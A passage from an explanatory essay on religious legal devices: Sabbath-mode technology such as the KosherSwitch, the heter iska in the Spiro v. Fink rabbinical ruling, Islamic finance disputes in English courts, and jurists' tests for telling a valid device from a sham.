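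Heinemann, of Star-K, tried to extend grama to ovens, but only on festivals, when Jewish law allows cooking but still restricts lighting and putting out fires. Isserles had permitted placing a candle on a festival where a later wind would blow it out, without mentioning great loss. One later commentator suggested that "perhaps" Isserles's great-loss limit applies only to the Sabbath, and Heinemann read this suggestion as a full endorsement. On an oven in Sabbath mode, pressing the keys has no immediate effect. The oven checks its settings at random and adjusts the heat 15 to 25 seconds later. Heinemann allowed people to press the keys on a festival for any reason.

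In 2008, Elyashiv, Wosner and Moshe Sternbuch in Israel, along with several American authorities, forbade it. Sternbuch was particularly concerned about what else the argument would permit. If grama needs no justification on a festival, anyone could chat on a Zomet phone all day, which nobody accepts. Zomet itself doesn't allow non-essential use of its grama products on festivals. Jachter concludes that Heinemann's ruling is outside the mainstream and that people should not rely on it.

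### The KosherSwitch

Halperin's institute had also designed a light switch that, when off, blocks a light pulse the device sends at random intervals. Moving the switch lets the next pulse through, which closes the circuit. The designers argued that the user only removes an obstacle, and that this is even more indirect than grama. They could therefore have allowed the switch for everyone, but they restricted it to the ill and to security needs. They wrote that an onlooker could not tell it from an ordinary switch and might conclude that all switches are permitted.

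The KosherSwitch, invented by Menashe Kalati, adds chance to this design. The user slides a piece of plastic, connected to nothing electrical, out of the path of the light pulse. At each interval the device draws a random number below 100 and sends a pulse only if the number passes a randomly set threshold. If the pulse gets through, the device draws another number and turns on the lamp only if that one passes too.

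Suppose each of the two draws succeeds seven times in ten. Both succeed 49 percent of the time, or roughly half, so the chance that the lamp has come on after *n* independent checks is about 1 − (1/2)ⁿ.

| Checks | Chance that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.9999% |

With a check every six seconds, the user would have a 97 percent chance of light within half a minute. After two minutes, the chance of still being in the dark would be about one in a million. Lowering the odds would only lengthen the wait. At one chance in a hundred per check, the chance of light would reach 97 percent after about 350 checks, or 35 minutes. The real switch seems to be fast. Rabbi Aryeh Leibowitz, who called it brilliant, says in Orthodox Union's *Is the KosherSwitch Kosher?* (2015) that in theory the light might stay off until after the Sabbath, but "practically,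 it turns on after 30 seconds".

The legal question is whether to consider the uncertainty of one check or of all the checks together. The American rabbi Yair Hoffman asks why anyone should consider a single check when the light is a "mathematical certainty" over a series of them. Hoffman overstates this slightly, since the chance never quite reaches 100 percent. But nobody would move the switch if he doubted that the light would come on, so the combined chance describes his act better. The device's escape clause is the possibility that the light never comes on, which is as remote as the chance of proving a loss under the strictest versions of the heter iska.

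Even if chance counts, it satisfies only some authorities. Student describes four theories of why the law permits some indirect acts and forbids others. The second column of the table shows how each theory might distinguish the jars from winnowing, and the last two columns give his verdict on the switches.

| What makes an indirect act permissible | Jars and winnowing | Institute's switch | KosherSwitch |
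|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the result | The fire needs time to reach the jars; the wind works at once | Passes | Passes |
| A result that may not happen | The fire may die out first; the chaff will certainly blow away | Fails | Passes |
| An unusual way of doing the work | Few people fight fires with jars; farmers normally winnow in the wind | Fails | Fails |
| A second force that is not yet at work | The fire is still some way off; the wind is already blowing | Fails | Fails |

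The third theory has the most prominent supporters, including Elyashiv and, in most of his writings, Auerbach. Student mentions a report that Auerbach did not regard a method as normal if people used it only on the Sabbath. The KosherSwitch might be permitted under that view, since it has separate weekday and Sabbath modes. Student is unconvinced, because the user moves the same switch in either mode and gets the same light. If the switch sold as well as its inventor hoped, it would also become the normal way to turn on a light.

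In April 2015 Kalati's company raised more than $45,000 in three days to start production. Its video featured rabbis who appeared to endorse the switch. According to Student, five of the rabbis the promoters named have denied approving it for common use. The Forward quotes a letter from one of them, Yehoshua Neuwirth, saying he had never considered permitting it "except for the needs of a sick person or security". Noach Oelbaum said on video that using the switch involves no forbidden labour, but he told viewers to ask their own rabbis whether it suits the spirit of the Sabbath. His son later said the company had misrepresented this as approval for regular use.

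Kalati maintains that his switch does not rely on grama. Yisrael Rosen, then head of Zomet, classed it as grama and said no Orthodox rabbi had permitted this method purely for convenience. Zomet sells competing devices, and Rabbi Mordechai Hecht, who appeared in the video without endorsing the switch, complained that such disputes are often about money. But Zomet accepts the same restriction on its own grama products. The Israeli news site Arutz Sheva reports that Yaakov Ariel, the authority who rules for Zomet, limits grama to cases such as heavy loss or illness. At the same meeting, Zomet presented a grama call bell for elderly or ill people to summon a carer.

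A patient who presses that bell and a healthy man who uses a similar mechanism to light his bedroom perform nearly the same physical act, but rabbis allow the first and forbid the second. Whether a device is permissible therefore depends on the user's need as well as on moving the act to the machine, and a manufacturer cannot build that need into the device.

### Voices, sensors and driverless cars

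Newer machines often need no switch. In *Halachic Smarts About Smart Technology*, a 2023 article in Jewish Action, Jachter considers whether a Jew may tell a voice assistant to turn on a light. The Talmud records a dispute about a man who shouts at an ox to keep it from eating while it threshes. Rabbi Yochanan held that the man's speech counts as an act, and the later codes follow him. Weisz and Feinstein ruled the same way on devices that respond to speech. Jachter adds that, by an argument Auerbach cited, even a machine controlled by thought would be forbidden if thinking were the normal way to operate it.

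Motion sensors are harder to avoid. The ultra-Orthodox news site Kikar HaShabbat describes families who arrived at a holiday apartment in Austria and found that the stairwell lights came on whenever anyone moved. One guest put small night lights on the stairs, hoping that the stairwell lights would then be unnecessary and so not count. Two Jerusalem rabbis, Shalom Yosef Gelber and Yitzchak Mordechai Rubin, had already rejected this reasoning in a published ruling. They wrote that walking past such a sensor is a direct act, like pressing an accelerator or pulling a trigger. Their solution was to cover a thin strip of the sensor before the Sabbath, which left a path along the wall where it could not detect movement.

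Driverless cars may raise some of the same questions as elevators. In The Forward's *You can't drive on Shabbat, but can a self-driving car drive you?*, several rabbis said that a car might technically be permissible if the passenger programmed the whole trip beforehand and could intervene only in an emergency. In a later Forward article, *Are self-driving cars kosher?*, the San Francisco rabbi Joel Landau was more doubtful, because a car that adjusts to its passengers' weight would raise the same problem as many elevators.

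Menachem Perl, the current head of Zomet, rejects routine Sabbath travel on Israel's planned driverless metro. He told Arutz Sheva that safety would require control-room staff to deal with faults during the Sabbath. He would make exceptions for doctors and security personnel, and possibly for someone visiting a dangerously ill patient. But he would object to the metro even without a control room, because he thinks the Sabbath also depends on what he calls rest of the soul, which people lose if they can scatter from place to place, even to pray or to see their parents. A Sabbath elevator, by contrast, only brings a person from the ground to his home.

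### The spirit of the day

Perl's objection is the one Nahmanides had in mind, and it can't be resolved by designing a better circuit. The Conservative rabbi Daniel Nevins imagines a coffee machine that recognises each member of a household and pours the right drink. In The Jewish Chronicle's *What can rabbis say in an age of driverless cars*, he asks what people would lose on a Sabbath when machines anticipated everything they wanted. Hoffman worries more that children who grow up using a KosherSwitch at home might turn on ordinary lights elsewhere.

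A columnist in The Jewish Chronicle finds this unpersuasive. Every Orthodox family the columnist knows already uses a timer for the lights, a hotplate to warm food and an urn for hot drinks. If these have not destroyed the spirit of the day, it is hard to see why a switch would. One answer is that a timer requires people to make all their decisions on Friday, while a switch lets them keep managing their surroundings during the Sabbath. This distinction would allow timers and elevators but exclude the KosherSwitch, which roughly matches most of the rulings.

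Defenders also argue that being able to take part in the Sabbath is part of its spirit. Without an elevator, someone in a wheelchair on the eighth floor spends the day alone at home while the neighbours go to synagogue. The rabbis who met after the 2009 ban said the public was waiting for clear instructions, particularly for the sick, the elderly, their carers, and pregnant women and new mothers. The argument is strong for elevators and call bells, but it gives little support to a healthy person who wants to change the lighting.

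Because the technical case against electricity is weak, the spirit of the day matters more. In The Daily Beast's *How Orthodox Jews Get Through Sabbath in Our Tech Dystopia*, David Zvi Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology, says that the ban has "very thin legal footing" but has lasted because it preserves the character of the day. If he is right, a device could satisfy every theory of grama and still defeat the main reason for keeping the ban.

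Smart homes may cast doubt on the permission for timers. JNS's *Do Shabbat rules apply to smart devices?* reports that Daniel Turgeman, at a symposium in Jerusalem on 10 May 2026, discussed whether the owner of a home that an AI system runs on its own is free of any violation, or must let the home rest, as the Torah requires for an ox or a donkey. If rabbis classed such a home with animals instead of tools, the owner would have to leave it idle throughout the Sabbath.

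## What courts decide when one party relies on the form

Little money is at stake in a device like the Sabbath lamp, but with the financial devices, one party can gain a great deal by taking the form literally. While a venture does well, both sides receive what they expected and have little reason to argue over whether the money was a loan. If it fails, the person who received the money may say that he was only a manager, so the investor bears the loss, or that the contract disguised forbidden interest, so he owes nothing. A court then has to decide which parts of the paperwork to enforce.

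### Spiro v. Fink

In January 2024 Jonathan Spiro gave his friend Eric Fink a cheque for $500,000 with the memo "Investment/Loan Per Agreement". Fink put the money into a brokerage account at Chase with about $1.5 million of his own. Over the next seven months, trading losses wiped out more than 75 percent of the account. Spiro wanted his money back with interest, but Fink answered that Spiro had invested it and lost most of it.

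They took the dispute to a rabbinical court, the Beth Din of America, which ruled on 30 December 2025. The court published the ruling as *Spiro v. Fink* (2025) after changing the parties' names and perhaps other details.

The two men had signed an ordinary promissory note and an iska. The note required Fink to repay $500,000 with 4 percent annual interest by 1 January 2025, or within thirty days if Spiro asked sooner. The iska made the whole sum a bailment. All profits and losses belonged to Spiro, and Fink earned a yearly fee of 1.5 percent of the money plus 15 percent of any profit. Fink could prove a loss only through two qualified witnesses, and he had to swear to the amount of any profit. To avoid the oath, he could return the principal with 85 percent of the profits or 4 percent a year, whichever was greater. Under a supremacy clause, the iska prevailed wherever the documents conflicted.

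If the loss fell on Spiro, he would recover less than $125,000. Under the note he would get all $500,000 plus interest.

Spiro argued that the iska only made the interest permissible and left the loan as it was. On 26 December 2023 he had emailed Fink the iska, with a link to an article explaining that American courts enforce such agreements as notes. Fink relied on the supremacy clause and on the monthly account reports he had sent Spiro, one of which Spiro had answered "Good stuff." Fink added that he had no reason to borrow from a friend when his broker would have lent him money to trade with. Spiro replied that Fink may have wanted to avoid a broker's demands for more cash when prices fell, and that he himself had followed the results only because he wanted Fink to be able to repay him.

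According to Rosensweig, the judges agreed with Fink that the iska governed the deal. This didn't help him, because the iska also contained the witness clause. Fink offered Chase's account statements as proof of the loss and argued that nobody could suspect the bank of inventing it. When the judges refused the statements, he offered to bring two Chase employees to testify that the statements were reliable. The judges refused this too, reasoning that the statements would have been enough in an ordinary court case, but that the parties had included the clause to require more.

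The clause didn't define a qualified witness, but the iska adopted the guidelines of *Brit Yehudah*, the modern code, which requires witnesses who are valid under Jewish law. Two such witnesses can decide a case on their word alone, so the law restricts who may testify and requires them to have seen the facts themselves. The judges asked Fink whether two valid witnesses had watched him deposit the cheque. He said no, and he conceded that nobody had watched the trades either.

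The court ordered him to pay $539,945.21, which is the principal plus simple interest at 4 percent for the 729 days from 1 January 2024 to the ruling.

Jewish law allows a rabbinical court to reach a compromise close to the strict law, and the judges wrote that they might have relaxed the witness clause if they had thought it did not reflect what the parties wanted. But they found that both men had meant the iska to imitate the note. Fink had proposed the form of the note, and Spiro had explained to him by email how such deals work. The Beth Din of America treated this intention as a reason to apply the clause strictly, though a critic of the heter iska would cite it as evidence of a sham.

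### Escape clauses that nobody can use

The ruling worries Rosensweig because the witnesses and the oath make the contract an investment. If a manager can use neither, he bears all the risk, and the contract may be a loan.

The witness clause dates from a time when people could see a business fail. In Rosensweig's example, two men could watch an investor hand over his money, the manager buy a fishing boat with it, and the boat sink. In a brokerage account, computers change the balances, and a share loses value because people around the world want to sell it. Rosensweig doubts that an eyewitness would have any event to see.

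Two witnesses could presumably sit beside the manager and watch his screen. The judges' question about the deposit suggests they thought some observation was possible. But the witnesses would be reading the broker's records, which the court had just refused to accept on paper.

Rosensweig describes a dilemma. If the judges interpreted the clause correctly, it is doubtful that any manager who trades electronically can ever prove a loss, so the "investor" may be collecting interest. If they were wrong and statements are enough, an investor's money is unsafe whenever the manager keeps it at a large financial firm. A cautious lender could name two people as the only acceptable witnesses, as Isserlin originally advised, or require the witnesses to have seen the loss themselves. Either change would protect his money better but make the contract harder to defend as an investment. *Chelkat Binyamin*'s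 more lenient reading, which lets witnesses examine the business's records, would have cost Spiro about three-quarters of his principal.

The difficulty does not affect every iska. Someone who renovates a building in Brooklyn buys materials and pays workers, and witnesses could see at least some of that.

Fink never asked to swear that he had earned no profit. If he had, and the court had accepted his oath, he would have owed the principal but not the $39,945.21 return. Rosensweig suggests that Fink may have been reluctant to swear, expected the court to refuse the oath, or thought he would win anyway because of the losses. Judges may bar a litigant they consider untrustworthy from swearing, and in practice rabbinical courts no longer let anyone swear.

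On this reasoning, the strict interpretation that won Spiro his case also casts doubt on whether religious law allowed him to accept the 4 percent. Rosensweig does not declare the contract void. He leaves open whether an iska can still both protect an investor's money and avoid ribbit.

### American courts enforce the note

Before going to the rabbis, Spiro's lawyers sent Fink a demand letter that dismissed the iska. They quoted *Edelkind v. Fairmont Funding*, in which a federal district court described heter iska agreements as "a compliance in form with Hebraic law" that leaves the terms of a note unchanged.

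New York's state courts take the same view. The Commercial Division Blog's *Heter Iska Enforced as a Note, Not a Partnership Agreement* (2015), which Spiro had emailed, reports on *Kirzner v. Plasticware*. One defendant argued that the note was really a partnership document under a heter iska. The judge rejected the argument and enforced the note.

The defendants in the New York Courts' *Junik v. Weisz* (2024) made the more modest argument that the court needed a trial to find out what the parties had agreed, because the iska and the note had different terms. The judge answered that the note clearly showed a loan and that the iska did not affect it. He gave the lenders judgment under a fast procedure for suits on notes, which allows little evidence from outside the note. *The Proof Is in the Note* (2024), a legal commentary on the case, suggests that people who want to use this procedure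 could avoid drafting other documents alongside the note. Most lenders could follow that advice, but an observant Jewish lender needs the iska to make his return permissible.

Spiro would probably have recovered much the same amount from a civil court. But Fink could have won before the rabbis by producing two valid witnesses to the loss, which would have made no difference to a civil judge who enforced the note.

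For this reason Rosensweig thinks that an iska is probably ineffective if the parties rely on civil courts, since the investor then never faces even a remote risk of sharing a loss. Some authorities also let the parties sign a promissory note, so that the investor can recover his money in civil court if the manager breaks the agreement. The supremacy clause is meant to ensure that the iska still defines what the manager owes.

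A drafter can also require the parties to take disputes to a rabbinical court. Ryesky's *Secular Law Enforcement of the Heter 'Iska* concludes that secular courts will very likely decide iska cases contrary to Jewish law, however well the iska is drafted. But an earlier part of the article, on the website Jewish Law, says the court in one case would probably have enforced a clause that specifically sent disputes to a rabbinical court. Such clauses do not keep every dispute out of civil court. In *Weiss v. Alliance Equity Group, LLC* (New York Courts, 2026), the iska for a $2 million loan to buy nursing homes named a rabbinical court to settle disputes about it, yet the parties were litigating in New York by March 2026.

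### Islamic contracts in English courts

The parties to most sukuk deals choose a secular law to govern them. Ogali, in *Lady Justice Cannot Hear Your Prayers*, thinks this is why doubts about religious compliance have not seriously obstructed the international market. English law is a common choice for sukuk and other Islamic contracts, so English judges have had to decide what happens when a company that has taken the money argues that its own contract broke Islamic law.

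*Beximco Pharmaceuticals Ltd & Ors v Shamil Bank of Bahrain EC* (2004), a Court of Appeal case, involved about $49.7 million. Shamil Bank, an Islamic bank in Bahrain, had advanced $15 million to companies in the Bangladeshi Beximco group in December 1995 and another $15 million in July 1996. Both advances took the form of a murabaha, in which one Beximco company would buy goods as the bank's agent and another would buy them from the bank at a markup. When the companies fell behind, the parties replaced the debts with leases, under which the bank was to receive title to some of the companies' assets and charge the companies for using them. The companies defaulted again in 2002.

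The companies then argued that all these contracts were disguised loans at interest. One Beximco director stated that both sides had known this from the start and had been content "to dress the loan transactions up". The companies said that nobody had spent the money on goods or ever intended to, and the bank did not contradict them. They relied on a clause that made the agreements subject to English law "Subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a".

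The two expert witnesses disagreed about what makes a murabaha valid. Dr Lau, for the bank, thought it was enough that the bank's religious board had certified the agreements and the bank had paid out the money according to their terms. Khalil-ur-Rehman Khan, a retired Pakistani judge who gave evidence for Beximco, said the parties must actually carry out the sale, and that a board's certificate would not bind a court applying Islamic law.

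Beximco's lawyer argued that the basic requirements were clear enough for an English judge to apply. He cited *Islamic Investment Company of the Gulf v Symphony Gems*, a High Court case from February 2002 in which Lau had also given evidence. He pointed out that Lau had not suggested in that case that the requirements of a valid murabaha were hard to state.

The Court of Appeal upheld the order to pay without deciding between the experts. The European convention then in force allowed parties to choose only a country's law to govern their contract, which ruled out Islamic law. They could still have written particular Islamic rules into an English contract, much as a shipping contract can adopt an international code. But they would have had to identify those rules, and the clause referred only to sharia in general. The judges concluded that it merely described how the bank claimed to do business.

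Lord Justice Potter added that Beximco would probably have won if the clause had brought Islamic law into the contracts. The court therefore enforced contracts that it thought would probably have failed under the religious law they were supposed to satisfy. A bank that never buys the goods can apparently recover as much in an English court as one that does, so any pressure to make a real purchase has to come from sharia boards and auditors.

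### A company that cited its own charter

A Kuwaiti finance company, Investment Dar, had more success with an argument about its own powers. In *The Investment Dar Company KSCC v Blom Developments Bank SAL* (2009), in the High Court of Justice, the Lebanese bank Blom claimed the $10,733,292.55 it had placed with Dar, plus profit. Their contract was a wakala, an agency agreement under which Dar would invest the money for Blom.

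In a genuine agency, the owner of the money bears the losses. The judge quoted an example from British tax guidance in which an investor who expects 5 percent receives only 4 if that is all the investments earn. Dar, by contrast, had promised to pay Blom the anticipated profit whether or not it earned any. It would also compensate Blom for any loss, so Blom could lose money only if Dar became insolvent. Dar would keep any surplus as an incentive, the arrangement that Usmani later criticised in sukuk.

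When Dar ran short of cash, it argued that it had really been taking deposits at interest. Its own committee of sharia scholars had approved this type of contract, and Dar had promised in writing never to claim that the contract broke Islamic law. But Dar's founding document barred it from any activity that did not comply with sharia. English law governed the contract, but the law of Kuwait, where Dar was incorporated, determined what the company had power to do. If Dar had no power to sign the contract, its promise not to raise the point was void as well.

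The judge was sceptical of a defence that Dar's lawyers had produced at the last minute, but he accepted that it was arguable and needed a trial. Dar had to repay the principal either way, because it owed the money under the contract if the contract was valid and had given nothing in return for the money if it was void. He therefore ordered Dar to pay the whole principal without waiting for the trial and left only the profit in dispute. Gulf News' *Dar said it would not pay as the fixed return constituted interest* puts the promised return at 5 percent, or about $537,000 for each year of the deposit.

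The ruling alarmed people in the industry. Michael Rainey, a lawyer quoted in The National's *Islamic finance hurt by its day in UK court*, said the willingness to make such an argument damaged the credibility of Islamic financial institutions generally. The rating agency Moody's warned of greater sharia risk, the danger that a contract will turn out to break Islamic law. The case gave lenders a reason to worry that a borrower whose charter commits it firmly to Islamic law might use the charter against them.

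### Dana Gas and its own sukuk

Dana Gas, an energy company in the United Arab Emirates, raised $1 billion through sukuk in 2007 and restructured them in 2013, according to Dentons' *Choice of English governing law upheld over arguments of non-Shariah compliance*. A trustee held assets for the investors under a contract governed by UAE law. In a separate purchase undertaking governed by English law, Dana Gas promised to buy the assets for a fixed price if the trustee demanded it. Mondaq's *Dana Gas choice of English governing law upheld* explains that Dana Gas had to pay this price before the assets would pass to it through another contract under UAE law.

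In 2017, Dana Gas claimed that its own sukuk, due to mature on 31 October, were unlawful in the UAE and that it therefore didn't have to honour the undertaking. Two days before the London trial, a UAE court ordered the company not to take part, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Can the Sukuk Industry Survive the Dana Gas Dispute*. The English judge, Mr Justice Leggatt, went ahead without it.

On 17 November 2017, the High Court of Justice ruled in *Dana Gas PJSC v Dana Gas Sukuk Limited* that the undertaking was valid. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that UAE law prohibited the arrangement. Dana Gas argued, among other things, that an English court should not enforce a contract that was unlawful in a friendly country. According to the barristers' chambers Serle Court, this argument failed because Dana Gas would pay in London, so the undertaking did not require anyone to do anything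 unlawful in the UAE.

A UAE appeal court later lifted the order against Dana Gas, and the company asked Leggatt to set his ruling aside. *Dana Gas PJSC v Dana Gas Sukuk Ltd* (Lloyd's Law Reporter, 2018) describes the undertaking as an agreement "requiring payment of price although no title in property could be transferred". On that description, the company would owe the price even if it bought nothing, although the sale was what distinguished the sukuk from a bond.

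Some Islamic jurists might still approve of the result. *Dana Gas Sukuk default*, which applies Islamic legal maxims to the case, finds the English ruling apparently fair, partly because Muslims are bound by the conditions they agree to. This argument supports holding Dana Gas to its promise but does not settle whether the sukuk complied with Islamic law.

### Who bore the loss

The table compares Spiro v. Fink with the Beximco, Investment Dar and Dana Gas cases. In each, the party that received the money used religious law to try to avoid repaying some or all of it.

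| Dispute | Sum | Effect the court gave to the religious terms | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro v. Fink | $500,000 principal | Full effect, including the witness clause | Fink, who repaid the principal plus 4 percent |
| Beximco | About $49.7 million claimed | None; the clause only described the bank's principles | The Beximco companies and their guarantors |
| Investment Dar | $10.7 million principal | Possible effect through the company's charter | Dar for the principal; the profit went to trial |
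| Dana Gas | $1 billion raised in 2007 | None on the English promise to pay | Dana Gas, under the ruling |

None of these courts let the recipient keep the principal. The rabbinical court took the religious contract most seriously, but an American court that ignored the contract would probably have reached the same result. The iska leads to that result because generations of drafters designed it to protect the investor's money. Only Investment Dar gained anything from a religious rule, and it did so through a doctrine of secular company law.

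Four well-known disputes show how much an escape clause depends on the court that hears the case. Fink's clause was nearly useless before the rabbis and would have had no effect before a civil judge. Under English law, a murabaha customer may likewise owe the full price for goods the bank never bought, although in religious law the purchase was what allowed the bank to charge a markup. These disputes cannot show how often the forms fail, because parties who pay or settle never get a judgment.

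## How religious jurists tell a valid device from a sham

The courts in these disputes decided who owed money to whom. A religious jurist also has to tell believers whether using a device is a sin, and a legally binding device can still be sinful. Al-Shafi'i, who accepted both sales in 'inah as valid, held that a contract can stand in court even if the person who made it will answer for it in the hereafter.

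Muslim jurists have written about this since the late eighth century, when Hanafi jurists began to collect hiyal (legal devices) in books. Sadique (2008), in *Early Juristic Approaches to the Application of Ḥiyal*, describes these books as academic works that could include any device, permitted or not. One listed device was for a wife to end her marriage irrevocably by renouncing Islam, and opponents accused the writers of recommending it.

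Defenders describe an acceptable device as a makhraj, or way out, and cite Qur'an 65:2, which promises one to those who fear God. In Qur'an 38:44, Job has sworn to strike his wife, by tradition a hundred times, and God tells him to use a bundle of twigs so that he doesn't break his oath. According to Sadique, jurists largely agree about devices that secure someone's right or prevent a wrong by lawful means, but disagree about lawful transactions used for an unlawful end. Ibn Hajar al-Asqalani, a fifteenth-century Shafi'i scholar, found that some jurists considered such transactions fully valid, some void, and others valid but sinful. Sadique links the first position to the Hanafis, the second to the early Malikis and Hanbalis, and the third to al-Shafi'i.

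The rabbis' term ha'arama covers a similar range. In *Circumventing the Law*, Elana Stein Hain, a scholar of rabbinic literature, separates "Solomonic" cleverness, which the rabbis admired as prudence, from the "Serpentine" kind, named after the snake in Eden (reviewed in Klein 2025). According to the publisher's summary (Penn Press), she finds neither consistent acceptance nor consistent rejection of ha'arama, and uses "avoision" for the contested cases between lawful avoidance and forbidden evasion.

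### What the user intends

Both supporters and opponents of hiyal cite Muhammad's saying that actions are judged by intentions. Ibn Hajar relied on a related saying, that every man is entitled only to what he intended. On his reading, someone who uses a sale to earn riba has taken riba, and the form of the sale doesn't excuse him.

Islamic jurists can disagree about whether a marriage is valid when its only purpose is to let a divorced couple remarry. A man who has irrevocably divorced his wife may remarry her only after she has been married to someone else. Muhammad cursed the man who marries her just to make this possible, and the first husband he does it for. A jurist who judges by intention treats the marriage as void. A Shafi'i jurist can hold that the man has sinned but the marriage is valid, as long as the contract doesn't mention the plan.

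The Talmud discusses an animal and its young that fall into a pit on a festival. The owner may lift out an animal he means to slaughter for the festival, but Jewish law forbids slaughtering a mother and her young on the same day. One sage's solution was for the owner to lift out the first with the stated aim of slaughtering it, change his mind, and then lift out the other with the same aim. Klein says this case raises the question of whether intention means what the owner privately wants or how the law characterises his act. Stein Hain calls the second "performative intention".

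Stein Hain finds that the Babylonian Talmud is warier of ha'arama than earlier rabbinic works. It sometimes uses the word to mean lying, and it allows some devices only to scholars. In one story, a young scholar lies down on a ferry on the Sabbath as if to sleep, crosses the river and inspects his fruit. The Talmud accepts this because the rule is only rabbinic and a scholar would not go on to break it openly. Stein Hain considers whether the change came from within rabbinic thought or from the surrounding Zoroastrian culture. The Talmud uses a Persian word in one place where readers would expect ha'arama, which gives the second explanation some support.

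### Whether the device defeats the purpose of the rule

Qur'an 7:163–166 tells of a town by the sea whose people broke the Sabbath. The fish came to the surface on the Sabbath and stayed away on other days, which the text presents as a test from God. God turned the offenders into apes. Commentators usually explain that the offenders trapped the fish on the Sabbath with nets or pools they had prepared, and collected them on Sunday. Critics of hiyal (legal stratagems) therefore read the story as a warning against them.

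Yet the Mishnah reports that the school of Hillel let people spread nets for fish on Friday and leave them out over the Sabbath. Because the nets catch fish by themselves, they don't defeat the Sabbath rule if its purpose is to stop human work, but they defeat it completely if God was testing whether the townspeople could leave the fish alone. The purpose test gives opposite results for the same act, depending on the purpose the jurist sees in the rule.

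Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century jurist from Granada, gave the fullest argument for this test. As Sadique summarises it, people must share the lawgiver's aims when they use the law, so an act that works against those aims is void. The law gives each kind of contract a particular effect, and nobody may use a contract to get a contrary effect. Al-Shatibi also questioned whether the parties had consented. A court can't see consent, so it accepts the words of a contract as evidence of it. But someone who says "I sell" and means something else hasn't consented to a sale.

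The Maliki and Hanbali schools also practised "blocking the means", forbidding a permitted act because people are likely to misuse it. Their founders had a reputation for rejecting all hiyal, though critics found some that the schools accepted. Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century Hanbali, attacked hiyal with more than a hundred examples but still approved of some.

Jurists have never agreed on why God forbade riba. Islamic Law Blog's *Review :: Fadel on the Function of the “Interest Ban” in Islamic Finance* (2017) lists three recurring explanations: to prevent mispricing, to restrain extravagance and to avoid scarcity. A bank that charges a fair markup on a useful machine violates none of these purposes. The legal scholar Castellucci sees the ban as only one part of a broader economic vision, and reports the criticism that Islamic finance follows the rule formally while disregarding the law's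 authentic spirit. Appealing to this broader purpose makes a device easier to condemn, though it is harder to say exactly what the device violates.

### Whether the terms could operate

A jurist can avoid questions about motives and purposes by asking if the contract could ever work as written. If it couldn't, the device is a sham. The Taz applied this test when he forbade a heter iska whose witnesses knew nothing of the manager's business, and AAOIFI applies it when it requires a bank to take possession of a car before reselling it.

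Ibn al-Qayyim used similar reasoning to defend al-Shafi'i's reputation. In his account, al-Shafi'i allowed 'inah because he presumed that Muslims trade honestly, but never permitted two people to agree beforehand to exchange 1,000 for 1,100 and then bring in merchandise that neither wanted to buy or sell. The presumption cannot cover parties who have arranged to ignore the sale. Ibn Hajar answered that such a contract could be sinful but still valid.

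As with the heter iska, a drafter can satisfy this test by leaving only a small chance that the terms will matter.

### Need, hardship and other people's rights

Some authorities permit a device only to people who need it, as rabbis do with grama on the Sabbath and AAOIFI's Standard 30 does with tawarruq. According to Islamic Law Blog, Muslim jurists also made direct exceptions to the riba rules to relieve hardship, even when somebody would profit. One classical exception allows people to trade dried dates for an estimated amount of fresh dates still on the tree, although the law otherwise requires equal measures.

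Stein Hain concludes that the rabbis approved of ha'arama when it spared someone an undue financial burden, provided that this was not at another Jew's expense, or when it helped people avoid sin. For example, a farmer who redeems his second tithe, produce set aside to be eaten in Jerusalem, must add a fifth to the price, but the Mishnah lets him give the money to an adult child, who redeems the produce without the surcharge.

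The rabbis were less tolerant of devices that people could easily exploit. They disapproved of using ha'arama to do work in the middle days of a festival that could have been done earlier. One Talmudic passage sets a stricter rule for someone who cooks on a festival for the next day while pretending the food is for the festival than for someone who does so openly. A common explanation is that the open offender knows he has sinned and may stop, whereas the one who pretends thinks he has kept the law and sets an example for his neighbours.

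Hanafi jurists disagreed about whether an owner could use a device to prevent another person from gaining a right. In Islamic law, a neighbour may have a right of pre-emption, which lets him take over the purchase when the owner sells land to an outsider. The Hanafis considered it wrong to trick the neighbour out of this right once he had it. But an owner could prevent the right from arising, for instance by making part of the transfer a gift. Abu Yusuf allowed this because the neighbour would not lose a right he already had. His colleague Muhammad ibn al-Hasan al-Shaybani objected that preventing a right has the same effect as destroying it. The later Hanafi jurist al-Kasani called al-Shaybani's view the more cautious but followed Abu Yusuf.

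Syed and Omar (2017) combine such tests in *Hiyal in Islamic finance*. They would permit a device that meets five criteria: sharia objectives, the user's motivation, the means, the benefit and the rules on concessions. They present this as a possible "objective measure" of whether a product meets a real economic need or evades the ban on riba. It seems less objective than that, since two of the criteria require a jurist to identify God's objectives and the customer's motives.

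### Devices for a whole community

Some Jewish devices have the authority of a takkanah, a rabbinic enactment made for the community. The oldest is the prosbul. Deuteronomy 15 cancels debts every seventh year and warns lenders not to refuse the poor as that year approaches. The Mishnah says that Hillel saw people refusing to lend and introduced a declaration in which the lender entrusts his debts to a court, so that he can still collect them. The prosbul avoids the cancellation of debts in order to keep people lending, as the warning in Deuteronomy was meant to do.

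Jews may not own leavened food during Passover, so many sell theirs to a non-Jew beforehand, usually through a rabbi. The food stays in the seller's home, and the buyer normally sells it back after the festival, but he could instead pay the full price and keep it. *Circumventing the Law* (Shayne, 2024), another review of Stein Hain's book, describes rabbis who now invite their congregants to the sale as a ritual in its own right. Because these sales are held in public, it would be hard to accuse the participants of hiding an evasion.

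The sale of land is more controversial. Leviticus 25 requires farmland in the Land of Israel to rest every seventh year. Since the late nineteenth century, some rabbis have let farmers sell their fields to a non-Jew for the year so that work can continue. Supporters argued that the early farming settlements could not survive otherwise. Klein calls the mechanism dubious.

In her last chapter, Stein Hain asks whether these three devices and the heter iska are ha'arama or enactments, which the rabbis introduced to meet communal needs. The distinction explains why a private person could not have invented the prosbul for himself. But the prosbul is still a fiction, since the lender decides when to collect the debts he has supposedly handed to the court.

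### The case for formalism

Jurists who uphold the outward form have strong reasons. A judge can read a contract but cannot see what the parties wanted. If a hidden motive could void a sale, anyone who regretted a bargain could escape it by claiming such a motive. Ibn al-Qayyim himself compared al-Shafi'i to a judge who relies on witnesses because they appear upright. If the witnesses turn out to be liars, it doesn't follow that the judge approved of lying.

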